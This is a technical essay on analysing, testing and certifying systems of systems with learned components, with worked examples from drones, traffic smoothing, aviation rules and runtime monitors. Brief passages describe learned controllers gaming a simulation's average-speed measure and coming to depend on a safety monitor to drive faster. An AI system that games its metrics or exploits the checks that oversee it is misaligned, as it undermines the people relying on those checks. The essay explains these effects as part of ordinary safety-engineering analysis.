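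*Controlling interactions with other systems*, by Javed, Muram and Punnekkat, recommends a related method for systems of systems, called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Analysts take a list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "late" and "incorrect", and ask what each would mean at each point in the system. The paper uses the example of a quarry where driverless haulers carry rock between two crushers. A central system directs the fleet, people drive the loader and the excavator, and a worker can take over one hauler with a handheld remote control. By applying "late" to a hauler's position reports, analysts can see that the central system might send a second hauler into a space that the first has not yet left.

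The method begins with interviews and brainstorming, so the results depend on who takes part. A quarry operator can bring everyone into one room. Doing the same for San Francisco's streets would require people from Waymo, the power company, the police and the fire service, who would have to meet again whenever one of these organisations changed something important.

### Covering combinations of settings

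Combinatorial testing relies on a finding by NIST, the US standards institute, that most software failures involve only a few factors. If a failure needs only two particular settings at once, testers can find it with a set of tests in which every pair of settings occurs at least once, without trying every combination.

Raman, Gupta and Jeppu, three engineers at Honeywell, used a plan of this kind for a simulated system of systems in a 2021 article, which the International Council on Systems Engineering reprinted in INCOSE's *Systems Engineering Contributions from Asia-Oceania* (2026). Six drones fly in formation and change its shape in flight. Nine factors have three settings each, including the shapes at the start and end, the tilt of the formation and the strength of a gust of wind. A tenth factor has two settings. There are therefore

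$$3^9\times 2=39{,}366$$

combinations. The plan has only 27 runs, yet every pair of settings appears in at least one of them.

However, a plan can include a pair of settings without testing how they interact. Three of the 27 runs combine a triangular starting shape with the strongest gust along the first axis. In all three, the plan also appears to specify that the gust hits none of the drones, so the simulation never shows how such a gust affects a triangle.

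Learned components cause two further difficulties. First, testers have to choose which factors to vary, and a camera image has no short list to choose from. They can vary the weather, the time of day and the kind of object, but a detector's failure may depend on something they did not list, such as the pattern on a coat. Second, NIST's finding concerned ordinary software, in which a failure often depends on a few conditions written in the code. A neural network, the usual kind of learned component, combines thousands of input values at once, so the finding may not apply to it. However, a plan with only 27 runs is small enough to repeat every time somebody retrains a component.

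### Generating every short scenario

Some failures depend on the order of events more than on settings. Kristin Giammarco of the US Naval Postgraduate School works with a modelling tool called Monterey Phoenix. Engineers describe what each participant can do and, separately, how the participants' actions constrain one another. The tool then generates every possible scenario up to a chosen limit on how often events may repeat, and people look through the results for unwanted behaviour.

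The seat reservation system is small enough to check by hand. Programs A and B each make two lock requests, and the four requests can occur in six possible orders. In two of them, one program makes both of its requests before the other starts, and there is no deadlock. The other four lead to deadlock. Testers who run the programs may never encounter any of those four orders, but an exhaustive list includes all of them.

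The steps of two ten-step programs can be ordered in 184,756 ways, and those of three such programs in about 5.6 trillion. Engineers therefore limit themselves to short scenarios, hoping that most mistakes show up in small examples. An undesired interaction that needs a long build-up, such as a wave growing along a line of 28 cars, could be missing from the list.

Engineers can model a learned component by letting it produce any of its possible outputs at each step. A model of Uber's car in which an object's label may change at any time would include scenarios where the label keeps changing and the software keeps discarding the object's history. But the list of scenarios would not show how likely this is, and it would also contain a vast number of harmless or far-fetched label changes. The model would include these scenarios only if engineers had listed label changes among the possible events.

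### Simulating the whole system

In an agent-based simulation, each participant follows its own rules, and the behaviour of the whole system results from their interactions. Traffic jams, for example, form when enough simulated drivers respond to one another, even though no rule describes a jam. This makes simulation one of the few ways to look for emergent behaviour without describing it first.

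Statistical model checking adds a measure of certainty. Engineers state a property precisely, such as "no two cars collide within an hour", run the simulation many times with random variations, and count how often the property fails. To estimate the probability of failure to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of being further out, it is enough to make

$$n\geq\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

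independent runs. For an estimate that is within one percentage point 95% of the time, this gives 18,445 runs. The number does not depend on how complicated the system is or on whether its components are learned, since the method only requires running them.

Random simulation works less well for rare events. A failure with a probability of one in 100,000 per run would probably not occur even once in 18,445 runs. Engineers can instead have a program search for rare failures directly. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a program that receives a reward for each collision and learns by trial and error which simulator settings make a driving system crash. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) instead varies speeds and distances step by step, and tests Apollo and three other driving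 systems this way. Such searches can find failures that random runs would miss, but they don't show how often those failures would occur in ordinary use.

A simulation's results also depend on what it measures. *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (2021) shows that learned controllers can manipulate the average speed of simulated traffic, so a higher average does not necessarily mean less congestion. For example, if a simulation counted only cars already on a motorway, controllers could raise the average by keeping other cars from joining.

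Component owners in a system of systems may also refuse to supply their components for simulation. Outsiders then have to build substitutes from observed behaviour, such as the models that Gunter and colleagues fitted to commercial cruise control, and these substitutes may be only roughly right.

### Training a classifier to recognise bad behaviour

Thousands of simulated runs are too many for people to watch, so Raman and colleagues trained a neural network to label the drone formation's behaviour as good or bad. At each moment, the network receives the current and three previous values of the distance and two angles between every pair of drones. Six drones form 15 pairs, which gives $15\times3\times4=180$ numbers. The engineers labelled more than half a million such records, and the network's output matched 99.6% of the labels.

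They also compared one drone's performance with that of the whole formation. In some runs the drone met all its own targets but the formation behaved badly. The formation never behaved well when the drone missed any of its targets, so this drone's good performance was necessary for the formation's but not sufficient.

The 99.6% figure is less impressive than it looks because it appears to include the records used for training. Many of the remaining records probably came from the same simulated flights, only moments apart from the training records. If so, the network was tested on situations almost identical to those it was trained on.

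A second experiment better tested whether the network could handle something new. The engineers replaced one drone's ordinary controller with a learned controller that they had deliberately left half trained. The drone began to swing back and forth, and the network labelled the formation's behaviour as bad. The network had therefore detected a disturbance with a new cause, though it still visibly distorted the formation.

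The network cannot detect bad behaviour that leaves its inputs unchanged. If all six drones drifted off course together in perfect formation, for example, every distance and angle between them would stay the same. A classifier can also miss behaviour that its inputs do reveal, if its training data contained nothing similar. Raman and colleagues plan to retrain the network when new behaviour appears, but a person or another method has to notice that behaviour first.

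*Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (2021) describes a similar approach for software features, in which a program learns from known unwanted interactions to predict new ones. Such predictions could help engineers decide which pairs of features to inspect first, but ignoring the remaining pairs would be risky because the most surprising interactions are likely to be the least similar to known ones.

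### Proving that a collision cannot happen

Testing and simulation check particular runs. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a property holds in every run that a model allows. For the drones, Raman and colleagues wanted to prove that no two would come too close while they changed formation. If $d_t(i,j)$ is the distance between drones $i$ and $j$ at time $t$, and $\Delta$ is the minimum safe distance, the property is

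$$\min_{i\neq j} d_t(i,j)\geq\Delta\quad\text{for all } t \text{ from } t_m \text{ to } t_c$$

where $t_m$ is the start of the manoeuvre and $t_c$ is the end of the period they examined. A program called a model checker then either proves the property or produces a counterexample, which is a specific sequence of events that breaks it. A counterexample is very useful to engineers because they can replay it and see what went wrong.

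The engineers first had to simplify the problem by using a cruder controller, longer time steps and movement in a single plane. One tool then took about eight hours to find that a gust could cause a collision, and it ran out of computing resources when they let the time of the gust vary. A second tool translated the drones' program into about 2.4 million variables and 9.4 million logical conditions, and took about 700 seconds to produce a counterexample when they deliberately set the safe distance too high. It too reached the limits of the computer when they included the neural network classifier. These results date from 2021, and newer tools and computers may be able to handle more complex problems.

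Neural networks are difficult to verify because of how their units work. A common type of unit has two modes. It outputs zero if its combined input is negative and passes the input on unchanged if it is positive. A network with $n$ of these units has up to $2^n$ patterns of modes, which is about $10^{15}$ for 50 units. A verification program can often rule out large groups of patterns at once instead of trying each one. Raman and colleagues mention a method called Reluplex, which other researchers evaluated on 45 networks from a real application.

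A closed loop, in which the network's output changes the world and the world determines its next input, is harder to verify than the network alone. Over ten steps, the 50-unit network has up to $2^{500}$ possible patterns, and any uncertainty about the drone's position can grow at each step. Dividing the proof among components using contracts would reduce the work, but it would first require finding a contract that the learned component always meets.

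A proof also covers only what is in the model. The simplified drones could move only horizontally, so a proof about them would not cover the effect of a gust from below.

### The CIRCLES road test

The evidence in favour of simulation includes a large road test that CIRCLES, a group of four US universities, ran near Nashville in November 2022. The group wanted to smooth traffic and improve its energy efficiency, and *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) gives the project's target as an improvement of at least 10%. According to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*, the test used 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues and lasted five days.

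*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) explains how the learned controllers worked. A central server received average speeds for stretches of road 500 to 800 metres long, about three minutes late, and suggested a target speed to each car. A learned controller in the car then adjusted the speed and gap settings of the car's ordinary cruise control. The cars did not communicate with one another. The project also used control methods that did not involve learning.

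The researchers trained the controllers in a simulation with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and receives a score for the results. They simulated one controlled car and a group of human drivers behind a car that replayed real movements from the same motorway. They foresaw that if the score depended only on fuel, the best strategy would be to stop, so they also penalised large gaps.

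For one replayed journey, they simulated 200 vehicles, of which 5% had learned controllers. Fuel efficiency across all 200 improved by 12.67%. On the road, the controlled cars saved 15% to 20% of the energy used around them, according to brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a website's summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers. The measured result therefore looks better than the forecast, but the two figures describe different things:

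| | Simulated forecast | Road test |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | 12.67% | 15% to 20% |
| Vehicles covered | All 200 in a single lane | Those around the controlled cars |
| Learned controller | One that set the car's acceleration directly | One that adjusted the cruise control's settings |
| Source of the fuel figures | A mathematical model of fuel use | Largely mathematical models, applied to real driving |

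*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes the 276 cameras that recorded the movements of every vehicle along 4.2 miles of the motorway, but fuel use in most of those vehicles had to be calculated. No one could rerun the same mornings without the controlled cars, which makes the fuel saving harder to separate from ordinary differences in traffic.

Even so, the test is evidence against any strong claim that learned components make interactions unpredictable. The researchers had no specification of how thousands of strangers would drive, and they had trained each controller with no other controlled car nearby. The traffic still became smoother, as the simulations had suggested. A single car with a hand-written controller also smoothed the traffic during the same project, so the success did not depend on learning.

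The test hardly addresses premise 4, because one project chose all the controllers. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a related simulation study, suggests as future work training several controlled cars together so that they can handle interactions with one another. Competing manufacturers would find that harder to arrange.

### Confirming and discovering

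The CIRCLES researchers were confirming an interaction they already suspected. They knew that human drivers can create waves of slow traffic even when nothing blocks the road. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) had described experiments in which one controlled car damped such waves among about 20 cars on a circular track. The researchers could therefore build a simulation around the wave, choose a suitable measure and check the result on a road full of cameras.

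Discovering an unsuspected interaction is a different task. Engineers need a method that varies things nobody has singled out, and they also need to notice that the result is bad. A simulation that records only collisions may reveal a completely unexpected cause of collisions. It won't reveal that the same cars block fire engines, unless somebody watches the runs or adds that measure. The methods differ in how far they can help with each task:

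| Method | Confirming a suspected interaction | Discovering an unsuspected one |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting pairs | Often enough for written rules, but learned components need a test as well | Yes, between two components on the list |
| STPA and HAZOP | No, they identify what to test | Yes, if the people taking part can imagine it |
| Combinatorial testing | Yes | Yes, among the chosen factors |
| Scenario generation | Shows that it is possible, not how likely it is | Yes, in short scenarios made of the listed events |
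| Simulation | Yes, if the simulation is accurate enough | Yes, if the simulation includes the mechanism and someone notices the result |
| Trained classifier | Yes, for kinds of behaviour like those in its training data | Sometimes a new cause, rarely a new kind of behaviour |
| Formal verification | Yes, and it can also rule the interaction out within the model | Only new ways of breaking a property that someone has stated |

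Hazard analysis and simulation complement each other, because people can think of harms that no simulation measures, and a simulation can work through chains of cause and effect too long for people to follow. Neither is likely to find an interaction through a hidden channel, because people do not know about the channel and the simulation does not include it. Running the real components together can reveal such an interaction, but only under the conditions tested. In a system of systems, the owners may not run all the components together until the system is in service.

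## Why certification is difficult, and what can be certified instead

An assessor usually has to judge a system before it goes into service. *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, states that nobody can claim confidence in the safety of a complex system without understanding its emergent properties. If learned components and independent owners make that understanding impossible, an assessor can either refuse approval or look for something more limited to certify.

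### The four steps of an assessment

To certify a system, engineers traditionally divide its safety requirements among its components. They then collect evidence that each component meets its share, argue that this evidence together shows the system is safe, and control changes so that the argument stays valid. Entanglement and independent ownership make every step harder.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of dividing requirements. A self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing has to identify the pedestrians there and locate them correctly. For the car's learned detector, engineers turn this into the measurable requirement that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. With hand-written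 software, they would then trace the requirement to particular lines of code, but no particular parameters of a neural network correspond to it.

Entanglement can also make such a requirement incomplete, because a new detector may meet it and still work poorly with a planner trained with the old one. A system of systems may have nobody to divide up the requirements, and no owner has to accept a share of them.

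The evidence for each component is also weaker. Engineers who test ordinary aircraft software measure how much of the code their tests run, because an untested branch may contain a fault. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this measure means little for a neural network. Every input exercises all the units to some degree, so a single test can score 100%.

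*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates the probability that a classifier will be wrong on a random input, weighting each kind of input by how often it occurs in operation. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of daytime images and 2% of night-time images. If 90% of its images are taken in the daytime, its overall error rate is 0.29%. If a delivery company that uses the vehicles moves more of its work to the night, and the daytime share falls to 70%, the error rate rises to 0.67% and the earlier evidence is out of date, although the classifier has not changed.

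Regulators have mostly avoided relying on separate evidence about each part to approve a whole system. They deal with interactions by examining the whole system and looking inside every component, as Rushby, a computer scientist who specialises in aircraft software, explains in *Compositional Certification*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Rushby knew of no stringent regime that accepted a whole system because its parts had been assured separately. In a collaborative or virtual system of systems, nobody has the right to look inside every component, and there may be no one to apply for approval of the whole.

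There is little guidance on interactions, even for systems with one owner. In *Controlling interactions between components*, part of an online guide from the University of York, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy asks engineers to identify and manage interactions that could make a system unsafe, but the entry under "Approaches for demonstration" is "To be determined".

The last step is to control changes. After a change, engineers normally work out which evidence it affects and redo only that. Entanglement and self-defeating improvements make this analysis unreliable, and separate owners may not announce their changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many applications depend on another company's language model, so the applications' owners cannot freeze the configuration that an assessor approved.

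### How much testing would be enough

An assessor might hope to skip the argument and rely on testing the whole system for long enough. If failures occur at random at a rate of $p$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-pT}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the test must be long enough that a system with a rate of $p$ would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

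$$e^{-pT}\leq 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad T\geq\frac{\ln 20}{p}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

Showing a rate below one failure in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours, or four months, without a failure. Designers of large aircraft aim to keep each kind of catastrophic failure below about one in a billion flight hours. Showing that rate would take three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft would need about 342,000 years of continuous flight, and a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

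Hand-written software cannot pass such a test either, and aviation regulators do not require it to. They assign software a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The higher the level, the more rigorously developers have to specify, review and test the code. Much of this work depends on detailed requirements and readable code, which learned components usually lack.

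Testing is more practical when the safety target is less demanding. If a company ran 1,000 driverless taxis for ten hours a day, 30 days without a failure could show that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 hours. But the result applies only if the taxis and the conditions they meet stay much the same throughout.

### How long a tested configuration lasts

Suppose a system of systems has ten constituent systems, and each owner releases an update every 28 days. If the updates come at scattered times, there are ten every 28 days, so a configuration lasts on average

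$$\frac{28}{10}=2.8\ \text{days}$$

or about 67 hours. By the previous calculation, 67 hours without a failure would show only that the system fails less than about once in 22 hours. A longer test would usually be interrupted. If a full test takes a week, each owner has a 75% chance of not updating during it, and the probability that none of the ten does is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%.

Owners could agree to release their updates on the same day, so that each configuration lasted the full 28 days. Countries already do this with aviation navigation data, publishing planned changes to routes and procedures on common dates 28 days apart. The disadvantage is that if something goes wrong after ten simultaneous updates, engineers have ten possible causes to investigate instead of one.

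The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that every update makes all earlier evidence worthless. A new colour scheme in a navigation app is unlikely to affect how cars brake. Some owners also update much less often, and certified aircraft software can stay the same for years. An assessor needs a reliable way to tell which evidence is still valid after an update, and entanglement makes that harder to find.

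### Safety cases for learned components

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. AMLAS is a method for building a safety case for a learned component. Its stages cover the component's scope, its safety requirements, the data, training, testing the finished model, and installing it in the larger system. At each stage, developers produce evidence and fit it into a standard pattern of argument, which also records their assumptions.

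Hawkins and colleagues deliberately limit AMLAS to the learned component. Its users start with safety requirements for the whole system and assume that somebody has allocated them correctly. SACE (2022), a companion method from York, covers the whole autonomous system in its operating environment, and its safety case can include one made with AMLAS. Neither method gives anyone authority over a competitor's component.

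*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) shows how engineers can assess a pipeline without specifying its learned part in detail. Its example is a simulated aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A network with more than two million parameters uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's direction and its distance from the centreline, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The researchers fitted a statistical model to simulated runs and used it to calculate the probability that the aircraft would stay within two metres of the centreline.

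With this approach, the network's errors count only if they move the aircraft. An estimate that is briefly wrong may do no harm, because the aircraft cannot change course instantly. But the statistical model describes the network and controller that produced the data, so if the developers replace the network, they have to check or refit the model. Asaadi and colleagues warn that such a change can invalidate a safety case that an assessor has already accepted.

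Lee and colleagues propose keeping safety cases up to date with results from testing and monitoring, and storing each version in a registry that regulators and auditors can consult. A registry could help when systems have separate owners, if all the owners had to record their updates in it. They would still need to work out how each update affects them.

### Aviation rules

Aircraft used to have a separate computer for each function. Many now have integrated modular avionics, in which programs from several suppliers share the same computers. *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), gives an approved way to certify these systems. A supplier can earn partial credit for a program or a computer platform on its own, and the company that combines them does not have to repeat all the tests. In the United States, the FAA's *AC 20-170A*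 builds on the American version of the industry standard that AMC 20-170 uses.

Under these rules, a component can receive at most partial credit towards certification. EASA still grants the final approval for a particular aircraft, or for equipment that meets an agreed technical standard. The platform's supplier must list every condition under which its guarantees hold, and the company that combines the parts must check that all the programs together meet those conditions. The supplier of a learned component would struggle to write such a complete list, because the list would have to cover every kind of image or signal the component can handle.

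EASA's rules for AI are still proposals. In November 2025 EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a new draft of its technical guidance, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present.

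According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects developers to train a model on the ground, freeze it and keep it under strict version control. If developers later change the hardware or software that runs the model, they have to analyse which parts of the approval to redo. EASA will initially reject learned components at the two highest assurance levels, A and B.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) suggested questions that regulators could ask about AI. They cover changes in data and unexpected behaviour after deployment, but not how AI systems with different owners affect one another.

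EUROCAE and SAE International, which write aviation standards, are jointly developing a standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, their slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and the working group's page, *WG-114*, gives a new target of 31 December 2026.

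The first edition will cover only models trained on labelled examples and frozen before use, up to assurance level C. It lets developers treat several models and the code that prepares their data as one "machine learning constituent". A supplier can therefore assess a group of entangled models as a single unit, but only if it controls them all. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about how much the draft emphasises the way developers build a model, and wants more evidence about the finished model.

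Collins Aerospace developed a neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would be enough to approve it. The function is at level D, and the pilot chooses the altitude. This shows that an existing approval process can handle a learned component when little depends on it.

### Rules for road vehicles and defence

Three international standards cover different reasons why a car might be unsafe. ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, deals with electronic systems that malfunction. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a detector that cannot recognise a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI in vehicles, including training data and monitoring after sale.

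Under ISO 26262, a carmaker and its suppliers agree in writing who will do which safety work. This helps with components from different companies inside one car, but a carmaker has no such agreement with the makers of the other cars on the road. ISO 21448 treats other road users as part of the conditions the car has to handle. UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to have an approved process for software updates and to check whether each update affects the vehicle's approval, but it does not require them to test the update with competitors' cars.

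US defence rules come closest to assessing a system of systems. MIL-STD-882E, the military's system safety standard (2012, amended 2023), includes a hazard analysis specifically for systems of systems, but the analysis is optional for each programme. The standard also requires managers to keep looking for new hazards throughout a system's life, including after changes to interfaces or software.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (2023) requires tests under realistic conditions, including an enemy's possible responses, for weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves. If machine learning changes how the system operates, the military has to test it again. This rule is much stricter than checking only the interfaces, but it could be hard to follow if updates arrive faster than testers can evaluate them.

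### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is unusual in explicitly mentioning interactions between AI systems. A company that sells a high-risk system has to monitor it after sale and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, although companies can get changes approved in advance if they describe them in the original one. These provisions could reveal undesired interactions, but mostly after a system is in use.

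The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the Act, and the final amendment came into force in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Cars and aircraft mostly fall outside these duties. Flaherty explains in *Getting to trust AI* that AI in vehicles will remain mainly under the existing vehicle approval rules, which the EU is revising to include AI requirements. EASA has proposed similar requirements for aviation. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

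| Rules | What they assess | Interactions | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular avionics approval | Programs and platforms for partial credit, then the aircraft | Programs must not disturb one another through shared hardware | Engineers reassess the changed part and its effects |
| EASA's AI proposals | A learned component and the system that contains it | Mainly through the wider safety assessment | Frozen models, impact analysis and monitoring |
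| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | One or more models treated as a unit | Tests after installation in the larger system | No learning during operation |
| ISO 26262 | Electronic systems in one vehicle | Failures that spread between parts of the vehicle | Impact analysis |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | A vehicle's functions and its AI components | Road conditions and other road users | Monitoring after sale |
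| MIL-STD-882E | A system, or optionally a system of systems | Optional hazard analysis for a system of systems | Hazard reviews throughout its life |
| Directive 3000.09 | An autonomous weapon system | Tests under realistic conditions | New tests if learning changes how the system operates |
| AMLAS and SACE | A learned component (AMLAS) or a whole autonomous system (SACE) | AMLAS relies on the system's requirements, and SACE considers its surroundings | Developers repeat the affected stages |
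| EU AI Act | An AI system | Analysis after sale, where relevant | New assessment after a substantial modification |

### Certifying a limit

The main response to the difficulty of certification is for engineers to choose a few things that must never happen and build in limits that prevent them, whatever the rest of the system does. An assessor then only has to understand the limits. A fuse works in the same way, protecting a house without anyone having to predict which appliance will develop a fault.

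In some cases, limits on separate constituent systems add up to a guarantee for the whole. For example, suppose regulators required every cruise control to have a gain of at most 1, so that no car slows by more than the car ahead. If each car responds only to the one in front and the gains are $g_1, g_2, \dots, g_n$, the last car in a line slows by

$$d_n=g_1g_2\cdots g_n\,d_0\leq d_0$$

where $d_0$ is the leader's change of speed. This would hold for any mix of models in any order. Each manufacturer could test its own cars behind a programmed leader, and an update to one model would not affect the approval of the others.

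The manufacturer would have to show that the gain stays within the limit for every kind of disturbance, but tests of a learned controller can cover only some of them. The rule would also need an exception for emergencies, when a car may have to brake harder than the one in front. Even so, under the rule, manufacturers would test each car model instead of every possible line of cars.

### Isolation

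In modular avionics, the platform gives each program its own part of the memory and its own share of processor time, so a program that crashes or gets stuck cannot use up another's share. EASA wants the programs to be as well isolated as they would be in separate boxes, even with hardware failures or design errors. Rushby explains in *Compositional Assurance* that such architectures can guarantee some properties of the whole without cooperation from the components, which may be faulty or even malicious.

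Isolation can therefore close many hidden channels, but it does little about entanglement. It is meant to block all interactions except those the designers intended, and learned components become entangled through the intended ones. Even if a detector and a planner run in perfectly isolated parts of a computer, the planner will still depend on the errors in the bounding boxes that the detector is supposed to send it.

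Constituent systems also share the physical world, which no computer platform can divide up. Air traffic controllers solve this by keeping aircraft apart, usually by at least 1,000 feet vertically or several miles horizontally. The distance protects aircraft with very different software, but it means fewer of them fit in the same airspace. Cars in a city cannot stay nearly as far apart.

### Default rules

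A default rule settles disagreements between components, so engineers can add or retrain components without analysing how each pair might conflict. Suppose a car's cruise control proposes 100 kilometres an hour, its speed-limit assistant 90 and its collision-avoidance system 40. If the rule is to take the lowest proposed speed, the car slows to 40. As long as slower is safer, the result is safe if at least one component proposes a safe speed.

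The drawback is that any component can slow the car unnecessarily. If five components each independently propose a needlessly low speed 1% of the time, the car drives too slowly $1-0.99^5$, or about 4.9%, of the time. Adding a component can never make the car faster, so the problem grows as components are added. Developers may then be tempted to make their components less cautious.

Slowing down can also increase the danger. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. For steering, there is often no safer direction. If one component steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, averaging their commands sends the car straight into it. A default rule works only where engineers know in advance which choice is safer.

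### Independent monitors

Kopetz and colleagues recommend an independent monitor for systems of systems in which even a very small risk of harmful emergent behaviour is unacceptable. The monitor compares the state of the whole system with the intended state. Emergent behaviour takes time to develop, so the monitor may be able to detect a deviation early and return the system to normal or to a safe state.

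One proposal is a monitor that looks only at a system's states and not at the processes that produce them. A monitor for a group of drones, for example, could check the distances between them without any information about their control programs. Such a monitor is much simpler than the system it checks and less likely to contain the same mistakes. The drones' owners can also retrain their controllers without changing the monitor.

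Kopetz and colleagues argue that such a monitor could have prevented the Flash Crash by stopping trading in under a millisecond. It could have worked without information about the trading programs, but it would have needed a rule for identifying abnormal price movements. In the first moments, a fall caused by a runaway program can look much like one caused by bad news.

The futures exchange had an automatic mechanism of this kind. According to the joint report by the SEC and CFTC staffs, it paused trading in E-mini contracts for five seconds at 2:45:28 pm, and the price began to recover soon afterwards. This supports the case for monitors, but the pause covered only one market, and many individual shares kept falling after it. To protect the whole system, a monitor must be able to observe and stop every part that matters, which requires the owners' consent or a law.

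### A trusted controller that can take over

In an arrangement called Simplex, engineers pair a complex controller, which may be a learned one, with a simple controller that they can analyse fully. The complex controller normally runs the system, and a monitor hands over to the simple one while the system can still reach a safe state. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* traces work on this approach to the 1990s and describes how engineers can use assumption-guarantee contracts as the monitor's checks. ECSS's *Machine Learning Handbook* (2024), written for European space projects, gives guidance on using learned models inside a similar "safety cage".

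Suppose the trusted controller in a car does nothing except brake in a straight line. The learned controller may keep driving only while

$$d\geq e+vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $d$ is the measured distance to the nearest obstacle and $e$ is the largest possible error in that measurement. The time $t$ covers the wait until the next check and the handover, $v$ is the highest speed the car could reach in that time, and $a$ is how strongly it can brake.

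With a measurement error of 1 metre, a time of 0.2 seconds, a speed of 14 metres per second and braking of 7 metres per second squared, the limit is 17.8 metres. The calculation doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so an assessor could approve the monitor, the brakes and the trusted controller, and let the developers retrain the learned one as often as they like.

But the monitor needs data on the road conditions. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the limit rises to 28.3 metres. A monitor still using the dry-road limit would hand over more than 10 metres too late.

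The monitor also needs the positions of the obstacles. If it gets its distances from the same learned detector as the controller, a pedestrian the detector misses is invisible to both. A separate system with its own sensor can help, as Volvo's factory braking system probably would have in Tempe. But if the second sensor also uses a learned detector, the two may miss the same pedestrians. The approach works best when a simple instrument can measure the danger directly. A radar can measure the distance to a wall, but it can't show whether a person at the kerb is about to step into the road.

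A learned controller can come to depend on its monitor. If developers train it with the monitor switched on, it may learn to drive faster because the trusted controller always brakes in time. A later change to the monitor's limit could then make the car brake suddenly far more often. Developers can reduce this risk by penalising every handover to the trusted controller during training.

### When many constituents go to their safe states at once

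Whether a state is safe depends on what else is nearby. Flaherty describes a trial in which an autonomous Royal Navy vessel was travelling at speed through the Solent, off the south coast of England. It suddenly stopped, just before a helicopter crossed its path at 100 feet and 100 knots. The vessel had apparently treated the helicopter's radio position signal as that of a very fast ship. Giving way to such a ship was reasonable, and the water was empty. If another vessel had been close behind, the same stop might have caused a collision.

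Systems can also need the same resources to reach their safe states. Suppose 40 delivery drones from several companies are flying over a town when their navigation signal fails. Each is designed to land at the nearest depot, which has two landing pads, and each landing takes a minute. If the drones have ten minutes of battery left, only 20 of them can land, even though every company may have shown correctly that one of its drones can reach a free pad in time.

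In the Flash Crash, according to the regulators' report, many automated trading systems paused themselves when prices moved too far. Each pause protected the firm whose system paused, but the pauses also removed buyers from a falling market. The relays in the 2003 blackout also did more harm together than any one of them could have alone, as did Waymo's waiting cars in San Francisco.

To approve a fallback for one constituent system, an assessor must therefore assume something about how many others will use theirs at the same time. Owners can make that assumption safer by reserving capacity for emergencies, or by giving their systems intermediate safe states. For example, a drone might circle at a set height before landing, or a car might pull over where it does not block the lane. Owners could also set different trigger points so that the systems do not all react at the same moment. All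 of these measures require owners to share information about their fallbacks, but not about their learned controllers.

Airliners show that such coordination is possible. They carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control. When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units exchange radio messages and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. This works between aircraft from different manufacturers and airlines because they all follow the same standard.

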